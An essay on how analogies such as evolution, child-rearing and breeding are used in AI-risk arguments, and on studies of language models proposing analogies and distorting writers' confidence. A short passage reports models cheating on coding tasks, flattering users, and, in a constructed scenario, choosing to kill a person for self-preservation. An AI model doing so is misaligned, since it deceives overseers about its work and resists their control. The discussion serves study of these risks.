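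These objections are weaker against overlap. If two goals lead to identical behaviour on every training task, training can't distinguish between them, however finely developers control the network. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* points out that developers choose the training data and the reward for each action, whereas under evolution people learned from whatever they happened to encounter. Developers can therefore add tasks on which the two goals lead to different behaviour, provided they have thought of the difference and can construct a convincing test. Such a test can be hard to construct, just as it would be hard to find out how a person would behave as emperor by telling them that they are one.

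Pope also objects to the mapping. People who like ice cream grew up with it; they were not trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. On this view, the example shows two training runs in different environments producing different results, which is not alarming. A defender can reply that the brain's reward circuitry, including the liking for sweetness, evolved in the ancestral environment and now operates in the modern one. Learning within a lifetime would then correspond to what a trained model picks up from the text it is given, without any change to its parameters. Both mappings are consistent, but the example supports the inference only under the defender's, so a writer who uses it should say which mapping they mean.

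### Upbringing and breeding as rival sources

Barnett and colleagues propose human learning as a better match for gradient descent than evolution, because it acts directly on the connections in the brain that produce behaviour, as gradient descent acts directly on the network. In their example, a child who grows up in a culture where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral will very probably come to think so too. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", reversing the title of the book's fourth chapter. Upbringing also offers far more cases than the evolution of the human species, which happened only once, since billions of people have learned values from those around them.

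The comparison has to pass the same tests, though, and its prior association is more complicated than it looks, because cultures instil values in children whose brains evolution has already equipped for social life. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another of the book's online supplements, gives the example of a person who winces when they see somebody drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people predict one another partly by using their own brains as a template, and that they feel some of the pain they imagine. An AI system doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it must learn a model of people from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is why developers can't simply "raise the AI like a child" and expect it to become a good citizen.

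That may be a critical disanalogy, but nobody has shown that it is. AI systems train on huge quantities of human writing, and it isn't known whether this gives them anything that functions like empathy. Barnett and colleagues think the systems' faults already look human. They note that Yudkowsky and Soares cite the chatbot Grok's praise of Hitler as evidence of alien drives, even though Hitler was human. On the general point, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. Both points are correct but limited, because we would expect humanlike output from a system that has taken on human motives and also from one that has only learned to imitate them.

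*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* offers a third source for the analogy. Breeding has one clear advantage over natural selection, because it involves a person who wants a particular result, looks at each generation and decides which animals to keep. That person corresponds to the developers, who have no counterpart in evolution. The main objection is that breeders rarely give their animals power. A spaniel's docility is no evidence of how an animal with the same temperament would behave if it had vastly more options, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about that kind of change.

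Macagno and colleagues treat an analogy as placing both cases in a common category, and suggest examining that category. In an example they take from Boethius, nobody chooses a ship's pilot by lot, so nobody should choose a city's rulers by lot. The category is people whose work requires skill and makes them responsible for others, which makes the conclusion look sensible. For evolution and gradient descent, the natural category is something like "processes that shape a mind by rewarding results". But breeding and upbringing also belong to it, and they often produce roughly what somebody wanted. So belonging to the category is very little evidence of how well the results will match the aim. That depends on the details of each process, and an argument from those details is already about gradient descent directly.

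### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Matthew Barnett made a more general complaint in 2024, before the Mechanize essay. Cotra had compared AI to a chimpanzee that attacks people who raised it with care, and Barnett asked why the animal wasn't a golden retriever, which people also raise from infancy and which rarely seriously injures anyone. He allowed that the chimpanzee shows a bad outcome to be logically possible, but argued that an analogy's unpleasantness is no reason to prefer it when the aim is to show that a bad outcome is likely.

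This is the critical question about other cases, and the retriever is a good answer to it. The usual defence is that Cotra was addressing people who assume that a kind upbringing is enough, and one counterexample refutes that assumption. That is fair as long as the argument claims nothing more. In the same interview, Cotra and Wiblin also discussed a more reassuring comparison, Google Maps. Barnett replied that this was a weak argument to rebut, since well-informed optimists about AI no longer argue that way.

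The analogy is more useful with both animals than with either alone. People can raise a puppy and an infant chimpanzee in much the same way, but the two turn out differently, in large part because people bred dogs for living with humans and never bred chimpanzees for it. The pair therefore suggests that upbringing matters less than what shaped the animal beforehand. For an AI system, the corresponding question is which parts of training resemble breeding and which resemble upbringing, and whether the later stages, where developers teach it to be helpful, can alter what the earlier stages produced. The comparison can't settle this, but it gives the writer a question that experiments can address.

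People choose analogies selectively on other subjects as well as AI risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the presentation of any analogical argument "always partisan", because an advocate will stress the similarities and a critic the differences. How much this selection affects the support an analogy gives depends on how many other cases the writer passed over, and a language model can make that number very large with almost no effort. The remedy is to report the closest case that supports the opposite conclusion and explain what makes it different.

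Barnett's own, more drastic remedy was to largely stop relying on analogies and argue from detailed models and evidence instead. Critics answered that nobody can describe a system that doesn't exist without comparing it to something. They also pointed out that Barnett's sketch of the future, in which AI systems are born into human society and befriend people, brings children to mind. Barnett responded, correctly, that the sketch was a picture for the reader and was labelled as one.

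The critics have a stronger point about Barnett's description of this future as a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. An extrapolation is also a comparison, between today's AI and tomorrow's, and the writer has to choose which trend to extend. Barnett and colleagues choose the one from GPT-1 to GPT-5, over which OpenAI's models became far more likely to follow instructions. Another writer could be less reassured after extending a different trend, the growing length of the tasks that models carry out unsupervised.

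Extrapolating from today's AI models can give more support than an analogy with chimpanzees. Today's models and tomorrow's are the same sort of artefact, made by similar methods, so they have many plainly relevant similarities. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the main threat to this extrapolation, which is that a much more capable system may behave differently because it has options that earlier ones lacked. This difference is specific enough for both sides to argue about how much it matters.

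### When people can observe the target

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist called Doomimir promises empirical evidence and then cites human evolution. The other character, Simplicia, is disappointed because she had hoped for evidence about AI. Her complaint has become harder to dismiss as evidence about AI has accumulated.

One way to see why is to treat the analogy as a starting point for belief. Several philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses hold that an analogy can help to fix a hypothesis's prior probability, meaning how likely it seems before any test. It can't do the work of a test result, because it usually contains nothing that people didn't already know. Bayes' theorem then describes how results change the prior:

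odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

In an invented example, one reader is persuaded by the analogy with evolution and gives a 50% chance that a certain training method produces models with an unintended goal. Another is persuaded by the analogy with upbringing and gives a 10% chance. Both then learn of independent experimental results, each ten times as likely if the method produces such models as if it doesn't.

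| Results seen | Reader who began with evolution | Reader who began with upbringing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| One | 91% | 53% | 38 points |
| Two | 99% | 92% | 7 points |

The choice of analogy matters almost as much after one strong result as it did before, but hardly matters after two. The example is a favorable case, however, because it assumes readers agree on how to interpret each result, and in the real dispute they often don't.

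Barnett and colleagues argue that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares call such observations noisy, because developers trained the systems over and over until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be a poisoner, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. This reply is also an analogy, and it is weakened by the fact that people trust the colleague because they know a great deal about why people bake cookies, while nobody knows as much about why an AI system is pleasant. Even so, Barnett and colleagues are right that a theory can gain support from some observations only if it rules out others.

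Yudkowsky and Soares offer some specific evidence in the online material for their book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, ChatGPT's answers became extremely flattering after an update, and in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. But they count flattery and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) among the most plausible future risks, because existing systems already show both.

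The cheating supports the general worry, since developers presumably want the task done. It may fit the evolution story less well. People acquired a taste for something that went along with reproductive success, and mostly don't pursue reproductive success itself. A model that cheats to score well is pursuing something much closer to what training rewards, as if people had evolved a strong wish for descendants. If that is why it cheats, the developers got what they trained for, but they had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. A writer who knows of such cases has less need for the sweet tooth analogy, because the cases involve real AI systems and show more specifically what goes wrong.

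However, seeing a model cheat doesn't establish what goal it is pursuing. An experiment would be more informative if two possible goals would lead the model to act differently. For instance, researchers could teach a model that the grader of its work wants one thing and its users want another, then see whose wishes it follows. If they repeated this with versions from successive stages of training, and later versions followed the grader's wishes more often, that would suggest that training was producing the goal of satisfying the grader.

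Analogies can keep some value even where direct evidence exists, if they have a record of predicting it. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* tries to compile such a record. For example, bacteria can evolve resistance to antibiotics, just as models become more robust to hostile inputs when trained on them. Resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones where there are no antibiotics, just as models trained this way generally perform worse overall. These are good matches, but researchers already knew the facts about AI when they looked for parallels in biology. Using evolution to predict a result before the experiment would be stronger support for the analogy.

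### A scale of warrant

An analogy can support a claim that something might happen, that it deserves investigation, or that it has a particular likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the last two. Calling an idea plausible may mean only that it has passed an initial screening and is worth testing, and there is no reliable way to convert that judgment into a percentage. Charles Darwin made the more modest claim, that his idea was worth testing, when he compared natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals. He said the comparison made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and that he would then see whether it explained the facts.

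| What the analogy does | What it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a possibility | One real case that contradicts a general rule | A chimpanzee may attack people who raised it with care, so careful rearing does not guarantee a safe adult, and nobody should assume that careful training guarantees a safe AI system |
| Suggests a hypothesis | A clear connection in the source, and no known difference that would break it in the target | People came to want sweetness because it went along with nourishment, so a model may come to pursue something that went along with reward, and developers should test it where the two come apart |
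| Supports a probability | A fair sample of similar cases, or good evidence that the same mechanism operates in both | If most models from one training method turned out to seek their grader's approval, the next model from that method probably will too |

The probability example is hypothetical. It uses AI systems as its source because fair samples of closely similar cases are hard to find elsewhere.

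In the invented pair of paragraphs about evolution, the person's own draft stays at the second level. The polished version ends with a general law, which is a stronger claim than even one about probability.

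## What a language model supplies when asked for an analogy

People who ask a model for an analogy used to have to recall one themselves. Cotra got the chimpanzee analogy from a podcast, and most people who argue from evolution or nuclear weapons probably read or heard the comparison somewhere too. How much a model can improve on this depends partly on how badly people search for analogies without one.

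### How people find a source

The structural tests for an analogy apply once somebody has both cases in mind. Thinking of the source case is a separate step, and people are worse at it. In a 1993 experiment by Gentner and two colleagues, participants read a set of short stories, then later read new ones and said which of the earlier stories came to mind. In one early story, a hawk gives a hunter some of her feathers in return for a promise not to shoot at hawks. A new story about an eagle and a sportsman usually reminded participants of it, but one with the same plot and very different characters usually didn't. Trench, Tavernini and colleagues (2020), in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, put the rates at about 60% for superficially similar stories and 20% for stories that shared only a plot.

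Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar suspected that the laboratory task was to blame, because it made people retrieve somebody else's stories. For *Constraints on the production and evaluation of analogies* (1998), they asked participants to imagine that a campaign had hired them to argue for or against eliminating a government's deficit, and gave them 20 minutes to think of analogies. Of the 262 analogies they produced, 191 (73%) had sources unrelated to money, politics or economics, yet most of the analogies shared a systematic structure with the deficit problem. This is encouraging for people who argue about AI, because the participants were also coming up with analogies to argue a case.

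But people may produce distant analogies because they make them up on the spot instead of retrieving them, or because their memories hold more distant cases than close ones. Trench and Minervino (2014), in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval*, designed two experiments to rule out both explanations. One used popular films that the participants had already seen, and 70% of participants used the relevant film when the new situation looked like it, compared with 30% when it didn't. The other used episodes from the participants' own lives, and surface likeness again had a strong effect. Minervino and Trench (2024), in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, found the same with films and viral public events.

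The dispute has not quite ended. Critics of the 1993 experiment noticed that the eagle story shares most of the hawk story's plot as well as a similar main character. When they wrote look-alikes with no plot in common, participants recalled the distant analogies 80% of the time. Trench, Tavernini and colleagues then tested look-alikes that shared both objects and actions against look-alikes that shared only objects. One of their new stories was about a stingy woman who fastens her broken oven door with a latch to save the cost of a repair, and never gets round to calling anyone. Its distant analogue was about a professor who runs his textbook through an online translator and never gets round to hiring an English speaker. In their second experiment, when participants had also read a story with similar objects and actions, they recalled that story 97% of the time and the distant analogue only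 28% of the time. When the competing story shared only objects, they recalled the distant analogue 71% of the time and the competing story 72%. So people can find distant analogues, but not reliably when they also know a story with similar objects and actions.

A writer looking for a comparison for AI will therefore probably think of computers, robots and other clever creatures before, say, a fishery or a pension fund, even if the pension fund has the right causal structure. But experts are better at retrieving cases by structure in their own field, according to Gentner, and people also do better when they search on purpose. Trench, Olguin and Minervino (2016), in *Seek, and ye shall find*, found that people constructing an argument seldom thought of analogies unprompted, but that those told to look in other fields came up mostly with distant ones. Writers can therefore find some of what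 a model offers by deliberately searching other fields themselves.

### What the models can do

A few years ago researchers disagreed about whether language models could reason by analogy. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, often matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy puzzle. In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that GPT models did much worse than people on variants unlikely to be in their training data, which suggested that the models' earlier success came partly from memorized answers.

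Even in Webb and colleagues' own tests, GPT-3 did noticeably worse than people on puzzles made from short stories. In one puzzle, a teacher hears that the principal has raised his own salary but can't afford to raise hers, and she sets fire to his office in revenge. The solver then has to pick the better match from two stories about a sailor who blows up his captain's cabin. In one, the captain first announces a holiday for himself and none for the crew. In the other, the sailor loses patience and attacks the cabin before the captain makes his announcement. The events are nearly the same, but only in the first story does the captain's decision provoke the attack, as the principal's does in the teacher's story. Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) recount in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 chose correctly 89% of the time when the right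 story came first and 61% when it came second, although the order made no difference to people.

Inani and colleagues ran 18 of these puzzles on models from 2024, with the order balanced. GPT-4o scored 82% and the larger of two Llama models scored 85%, the same as people. When the models first wrote themselves hints about cause and motive, their scores rose to 89% and 92%. The puzzles that were hard for the two models weren't the same ones that were hard for people, so the models may well have been solving them in a different way. That hardly matters to a writer who wants a usable comparison. Tests of this sort lag behind the models. Donvito and Lieto (2026) wrote in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* that no one had yet systematically assessed systems as recent as GPT 5.2 on analogy and metaphor.

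Recognising the better of two analogies is also easier than producing one. The word-analogy study *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* tested production, though only of single words. On average, raters slightly preferred the models' completions to people's. On a seven-point scale, the best of the six models scored 0.18 points higher than people, and one model had no significant advantage.

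The difference arose because people gave a long tail of weak answers, while the models gave fewer. People's most common answer to an item made up 64% of their responses, compared with 85% for the models. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did slightly worse.

People usually publish the best of several analogies they considered, so it is fairer to compare good human answers with good model answers. The models' average advantage largely disappears in that comparison. The writer who gains most from a model is probably one who would otherwise have used the first analogy that came to mind. But models do sometimes find a comparison that nobody in a sizeable group of people thought of. Raters scored 1,869 completions that only models produced, and 217 of them beat the best human answer to the same item.

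Raters also tended to score rarer words higher, even after accounting for how well the word preserved the relation. For "diary is to person as crown is to", the models' "monarch" scored 4.00 and the best human answer, "king", scored 3.50. This may be good judgement, since rarer words are often more exact, but it may also mean that an analogy can gain a little credit from its vocabulary as well as its structure.

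### Ten requests, two or three ideas

In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) tested how much variety models offer when asked for analogies. They used ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and five small open ones. For each sentence they took from three collections of stories and metaphors, they asked each model ten separate times for one analogous sentence. Another model sorted each set of ten by topic. Human annotators checked a tenth of the groupings and agreed with 95% of them.

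When one version of the request told the model to be "as creative and diverse as possible" in its choice of domain, Shen and colleagues report an average of only about two groups for every ten analogies, and 3.5 for Grok 4.5, the most varied model. Their detailed results for the five open models work out slightly higher, at about three groups with the request for variety, and about two without it. Given a sentence that began "Don't judge a person", the models repeatedly used books and quiet rivers.

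Making the models choose words more randomly did little to widen the range of topics. One such setting raised an open Llama model's diversity score, which combines differences in meaning and wording, from 0.36 to 0.61, but the number of topics rose only from about 2.2 to 2.4. A writer who reads ten differently worded suggestions may think they have surveyed the possibilities when they have seen the same two topics several times.

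Asking for variety also lowered the five open models' average quality score, from about 4.3 to 3.8 out of 5. A model gave those scores, and it may be biased toward conventional analogies. But the drop is plausible, since the most obvious source for an analogy is often obvious because it fits well, and a less obvious one tends to fit less closely.

Each request started afresh, so the model had no access to its earlier answers. Somebody who asks for ten different comparisons at once, or who replies "not that one, try economics", might get a wider range. Shen and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people, and ten people might also say "book". The word-analogy study suggests that people would vary more, since their answers were more dispersed than those of every model tested, but giving one word is very different from writing a whole comparison. None of the sentences was about AI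 risk.

If the pattern does carry over, a model asked for an analogy about AI risk will tend to return the comparisons that are already common in writing on the subject, and many writers will receive the same ones. The model would then do little to correct people's bias towards analogies that look similar to their topic, because on a topic this heavily discussed, those could be much the same as the few analogies the model returns most often.

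### Analogies in a classroom

It is easiest to study whether the comparisons are correct in subjects where the right answer is known. For *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) worked with a Chinese high school and had GPT-4o write three analogies for each of ten textbook concepts, five from physics and five from biology. Three of the researchers marked the errors. Of the 30 analogies, 16 were correct. In some of the others, familiar objects did things that real objects can't do. Others misrepresented the concept or used one object in two different roles, which breaks the one-partner rule.

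The researchers then added four instructions to the prompt, including one not to force similarities that don't exist. The share of correct analogies stayed at 53%. Letting the model pick the best of its three attempts raised the share only to 60%. All five of the biology analogies the model picked were good. Of the five from physics, three were wrong, one was sound but asked pupils to imagine something that doesn't exist, and one was an ordinary example, not an analogy.

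Shao and colleagues tested four of these: two good ones about blood sugar and the immune response, the imaginative one about wave-particle duality, and a wrong one about nuclear fission and fusion. Pupils aged 15 to 17 who had not studied any of the concepts answered five multiple-choice questions on each and rated their confidence in every answer. Half could consult only the textbook explanation, and the other half had the same explanation with the analogy placed before it. After the researchers removed incomplete papers, 22 pupils remained in each group.

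| Material | Accuracy with the analogy | Confidence with the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, all ten questions | Higher | Higher |
| Physics, all ten questions | No clear difference | Higher |
| Wave-particle duality | No clear difference | Higher |
| One question on blood sugar | No difference | Higher |

So the analogies taught the pupils something in biology, but in physics the pupils became more confident without becoming more accurate. The pupils explained that the biology passages were long and an analogy gave them an overview, while the physics passages were short enough to follow without one. Across the whole test, a pupil's confidence had almost no relation to whether their answers were right.

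A correct analogy could also mislead pupils by leaving something out. On one question about the immune response, the pupils with the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower than those without it. The analogy covered plasma cells, which release antibodies, but omitted the other cells that recognise the invader, and some pupils concluded that plasma cells do the recognising. The textbook passage that would have corrected them was on the same sheet. The researchers interviewed four pupils from this group, and two said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer already seemed clear.

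With 22 pupils in a group and many comparisons, the result on any single question could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both subjects. It resembles a rise in an argument's persuasiveness without a matching rise in how well the argument is supported, although being sure of an exam answer isn't the same as agreeing with an argument.

Results were better in a second study, where teachers chose and edited the analogies. A physics teacher and a biology teacher each taught one class with model-made analogies and another without, for a week. Together they used six of the 13 available analogies and altered three of those. The biology teacher rejected a comparison between enzymes and a fast lift, because lifts carry things and another analogy in the same lesson was about transport. The physics teacher reported that the class with analogies scored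 nearly 20% higher on a ten-question homework. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the teachers knew which classes had the analogies and the homework comparison involved only two classes.

The most useful suggestion was one the biology teacher rejected. Amino acids join into a chain by losing water, and the model had likened this to combining building materials. The teacher thought this missed the point, but thinking about buildings led to a better analogy. To join three classrooms into one, you have to knock down two walls, just as three amino acids lose two water molecules when they link up. The walls correspond to the lost water, which had no counterpart in the model's version. Shao and colleagues later built a tool that gives teachers three analogies at a time to edit, keep or discard.

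The physics teacher also attributed the errors to analogies that have to supply a counterpart for every feature of a concept. The chain reaction in nuclear fission is like a row of falling dominoes, but nothing in everyday life corresponds to the conversion of mass into energy, so any counterpart a model gives for it will be false. The teacher advised comparing only one part of the concept.

When an argument compares AI development to evolution, developers have no counterpart in evolution, so their entry in a table of pairings should be blank. A model told to complete the table may well fill it in anyway, perhaps with "nature's plan for the species". The comparison would then look more thorough, but it would contain a falsehood where the two cases differ.

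GPT-4o dates from 2024, so 16 out of 30 is not a reliable estimate of the rate for a model of late 2026. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school physics. The more recent studies described above don't give an updated figure, because they measured how well the completions fitted and how much they varied, not whether they were true. How pupils respond to a fluent analogy is less likely to change with the model. If anything, fewer errors would give readers less practice in catching them.

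The researchers could count the errors only because the textbook had the answers. An analogy about a future AI system can have the same faults, but no one can mark it wrong, so the improvement in school science doesn't guarantee an improvement in analogies about AI risk.

### Why easy search weakens the evidence

Even if the model's analogy is good, finding it may be weaker evidence for the claim than it appears, because a model can find good analogies for false claims too.

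The following numbers are invented. A reader gives a claim about AI a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A writer looks for an analogy that fits the claim well. If the claim is true, the writer has a 0.6 chance of finding one, because a real mechanism is likely to have relatives elsewhere. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.3, because some cases will fit by accident. The writer finds one and publishes it. By Bayes' theorem:

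odds after = (1 ÷ 9) × (0.6 ÷ 0.3) = 2 ÷ 9

which is a probability of 18%. Now give the writer a model that searches so well that it finds a good analogy 98% of the time when the claim is true and 90% of the time when it's false:

odds after = (1 ÷ 9) × (0.98 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 1.09 ÷ 9

The probability is now 10.8%, barely more than the reader started with. The analogy may be identical in both cases, but a language model would have supplied one for almost any claim, so the reader learns very little from seeing one for this claim.

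| Who searches | Belief after a good analogy turns up | Belief after none turns up |
|---|---|---|
| The writer alone | 18.2% | 6.0% |
| The writer with the model | 10.8% | 2.2% |

The last column follows from the same numbers. When it is easy to search for analogies, failing to find one is more informative than finding one, because a powerful search that finds nothing is strong evidence against the claim. Unfortunately, writers rarely report failed searches.

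A reader who doesn't know about the model will treat the analogy as though the writer had come up with it unaided, and will move 8.2 points when 0.8 would be right. In terms of the earlier formula, persuasiveness is the same with and without the model, while warrant falls from 8.2 to 0.8:

G = (8.2 − 8.2) − (0.8 − 8.2) = 7.4

So there can be an unwarranted gain even if the model writes none of the final text. Comparing drafts would not reveal it, and anyone judging whether the gain is warranted would need to know how the writer searched for the analogy.

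The sameness that Shen and colleagues found makes this problem somewhat smaller. Suppose that each new idea from a model has the original chances of being a good analogy, 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it's false, independently of the others. Ten different ideas would almost certainly include a good analogy whether or not the claim was true, so finding one would raise the reader's belief only to 10.3%. If the ten suggestions contain just three different ideas, the chance of at least one good analogy is 94% when the claim is true and 66% when it's false, and finding one raises belief to 13.7%. A model with more varied ideas would find good analogies more often, but each one would be weaker evidence for the claim.

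All this rests on three strong assumptions: the reader learns only that somebody found a fitting analogy and doesn't examine it, the writer would have published a good analogy whether the claim was true or false, and good analogies are easier to find for true claims. Somebody who thinks a clever person can find a fitting analogy for anything should assume that one is as likely to be found for a false claim as for a true one. In that case the analogy was never evidence, and using a model doesn't change that.

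The discount also doesn't apply to an analogy that only illustrates an idea or shows that something is possible. The violent chimpanzee is still a counterexample even if the writer looked through a thousand well-behaved animals to find it.

The most important exception is an analogy whose mapping the reader can check. A defender of model-made analogies could fairly object that the calculation judges an argument by where it came from, which is usually a mistake. If the reader can confirm that the same connection holds in both the source and the target, the search no longer matters. The argument from the square to the cube would be just as sound if a model had found it on the fiftieth attempt, since anyone can work through the proof.

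Readers can check only some of the parallels in the evolution argument. They can't yet confirm that a much more capable system would keep pursuing some by-product of its training once it had other options. For that step they rely on how well the comparison fits, so it matters how many comparisons the writer or the model tried first.

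## What AI drafting does to confidence and wording

After choosing a comparison, a writer may also ask a model to write it up. The best evidence of how this changes a text comes from Röttger and colleagues, who had the same people express the same opinions with and without a model.

### The same opinion, written twice

In the main study, which ran in June and July 2025, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions, one of which was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each proposition, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph. The participants could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose whether they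 would rather use that paragraph or their own to explain their view to somebody.

Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model had written any of them. On scales from 0 to 100, they found the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer. They also rated the writers of those paragraphs 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. These figures leave out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since few people would publish a version they liked less.

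Röttger and colleagues tested whether the model only helped hesitant people show the confidence they already had. They compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

Models changed these impressions less when writers gave them more text. Across the 20 scales of this kind, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. With a full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if the instruction was to "improve" it and 4.8 if it was to "rewrite" it. Having a model polish a finished argument should therefore change these impressions less than having it work from notes. The changes were also larger for weaker writing. Writers who had seemed unconfident on their own (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, compared with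 2.6 for those who had already seemed confident (at the 90th).

### Did the changed impression do the persuading?

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues had 7,996 new readers rate their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the unaided ones. The difference was 2.87 points for paragraphs in which the model had most changed how the writer came across, and was not detectable for those in which it had changed this little.

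Trust followed a similar pattern. In a game with real money, 802 readers could give up to 20p to a paragraph's author, hoping to get more back. They gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. The difference was 2.49p where the model had changed the impression most and 0.58p where the change was smallest.

The 1.41 points are an estimate of the increase in persuasiveness (P) for short political paragraphs. Readers received the paragraphs at random, so the AI-assisted versions caused the increase. But the amount the model changed each paragraph was not random. Röttger and colleagues started with the pairs in which the model had worked from bullet points, removed those where the writer preferred their own version, and picked the 200 pairs whose ratings differed most and the 200 whose ratings differed least. Since models change weak writing more, the first group probably contains more poor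 human paragraphs. The 2.87-point gap could therefore be large because the unaided paragraphs were unpersuasive, not because the assisted ones were overblown.

The measure of change also averages over all 20 scales, so a paragraph that gives better reasons can score as high as one that only sounds more confident. Informativeness rose far more than confidence did. The result fits equally well with the view that unearned confidence persuades people and the view that extra information does. Separating the two would take an experiment that varied how confident a paragraph sounds while keeping its content the same.

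### Warnings, instructions and a trained scorer

When writers rated how acceptable they would find various effects of AI help, seeming clearer averaged 81 out of 100 and seeming more extreme averaged 35.

Röttger and colleagues first tested warnings by recruiting 669 new writers and showing 499 of them pop-up notices. Some notices explained that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the model's paragraph or preferred it to their own. Apparently, the writers either didn't see the problem in their own case or accepted it for the sake of better prose.

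For a further 769 writers, they added 113 words to some of the prompts, describing the problem and instructing the model not to distort the writer's stance. The model worked only from bullet points here, so the added extremity was high even without the instruction, at 7.4 points. With the instruction it was 6.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Choosing among several drafts worked better. Röttger and colleagues trained two scoring models on the readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted how extreme a draft would seem, and the other used the writer's bullet points to predict how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The system generated several drafts and kept the one whose score was closest to the writer's predicted score, penalizing drafts more for being too extreme than for being too mild. This cut the added extremity by 55%, to 3.4 points.

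But writers liked the results less, preferring the AI paragraph 49% of the time with the scorer and 59% without it. The chosen drafts also lost about a quarter of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, because readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find them confident and clear. Companies that sell writing assistants therefore have little commercial reason to fix the problem. Without the scorer, a writer could ask for several drafts and keep the one whose claims are closest in strength to their own, but nobody has tested how well that works.

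### Qualifications that go missing

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings, which gives more direct evidence about wording than impressions of a writer do. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgements were closer to the consensus of human raters than the average rater's were. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the finding sounded.

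On the scientific tasks, which also included rewriting the findings as news, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The other two, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3, raised and lowered it about equally often. When the original was tentative, four of the five models made it sound more certain 50% to 75% of the time. This is a concern for anyone whose draft contains "could" and "I'm not sure", because those sentences are the most likely to be made more certain.

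Using a larger model or giving explicit instructions only somewhat reduces changes in certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, changed the certainty of 75% of findings when asked to rewrite them as news, while the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 56%. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, the share of paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and increases became about as common as decreases. This removes the bias on average, but a writer who has one paragraph paraphrased still has a 40% chance of getting it back with the wrong certainty.

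Asking only for corrections doesn't reliably prevent such changes either. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that models told to correct grammatical errors also tend to swap in synonyms and rephrase correct clauses. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives a more serious example, from a set of 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku, instructed to fix only the grammar, removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently". It also reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The model also had an expert's comments on the essay, which may have encouraged it to change the content, so this isn't a pure test of proofreading.

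Models also broaden claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. Most of the ten models stretched the findings beyond what the originals supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

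*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* also reports evidence in the other direction, from an experiment in which people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Heavy users of a model took a neutral position 69% more often than people who wrote alone, while those who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like the unaided ones. This may differ from Röttger and colleagues' result because the writers in their study always gave the model a position to argue for. A model might strengthen a view it is given and stay neutral when left to choose, but neither study tested this.

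### More claims, and less accurate ones

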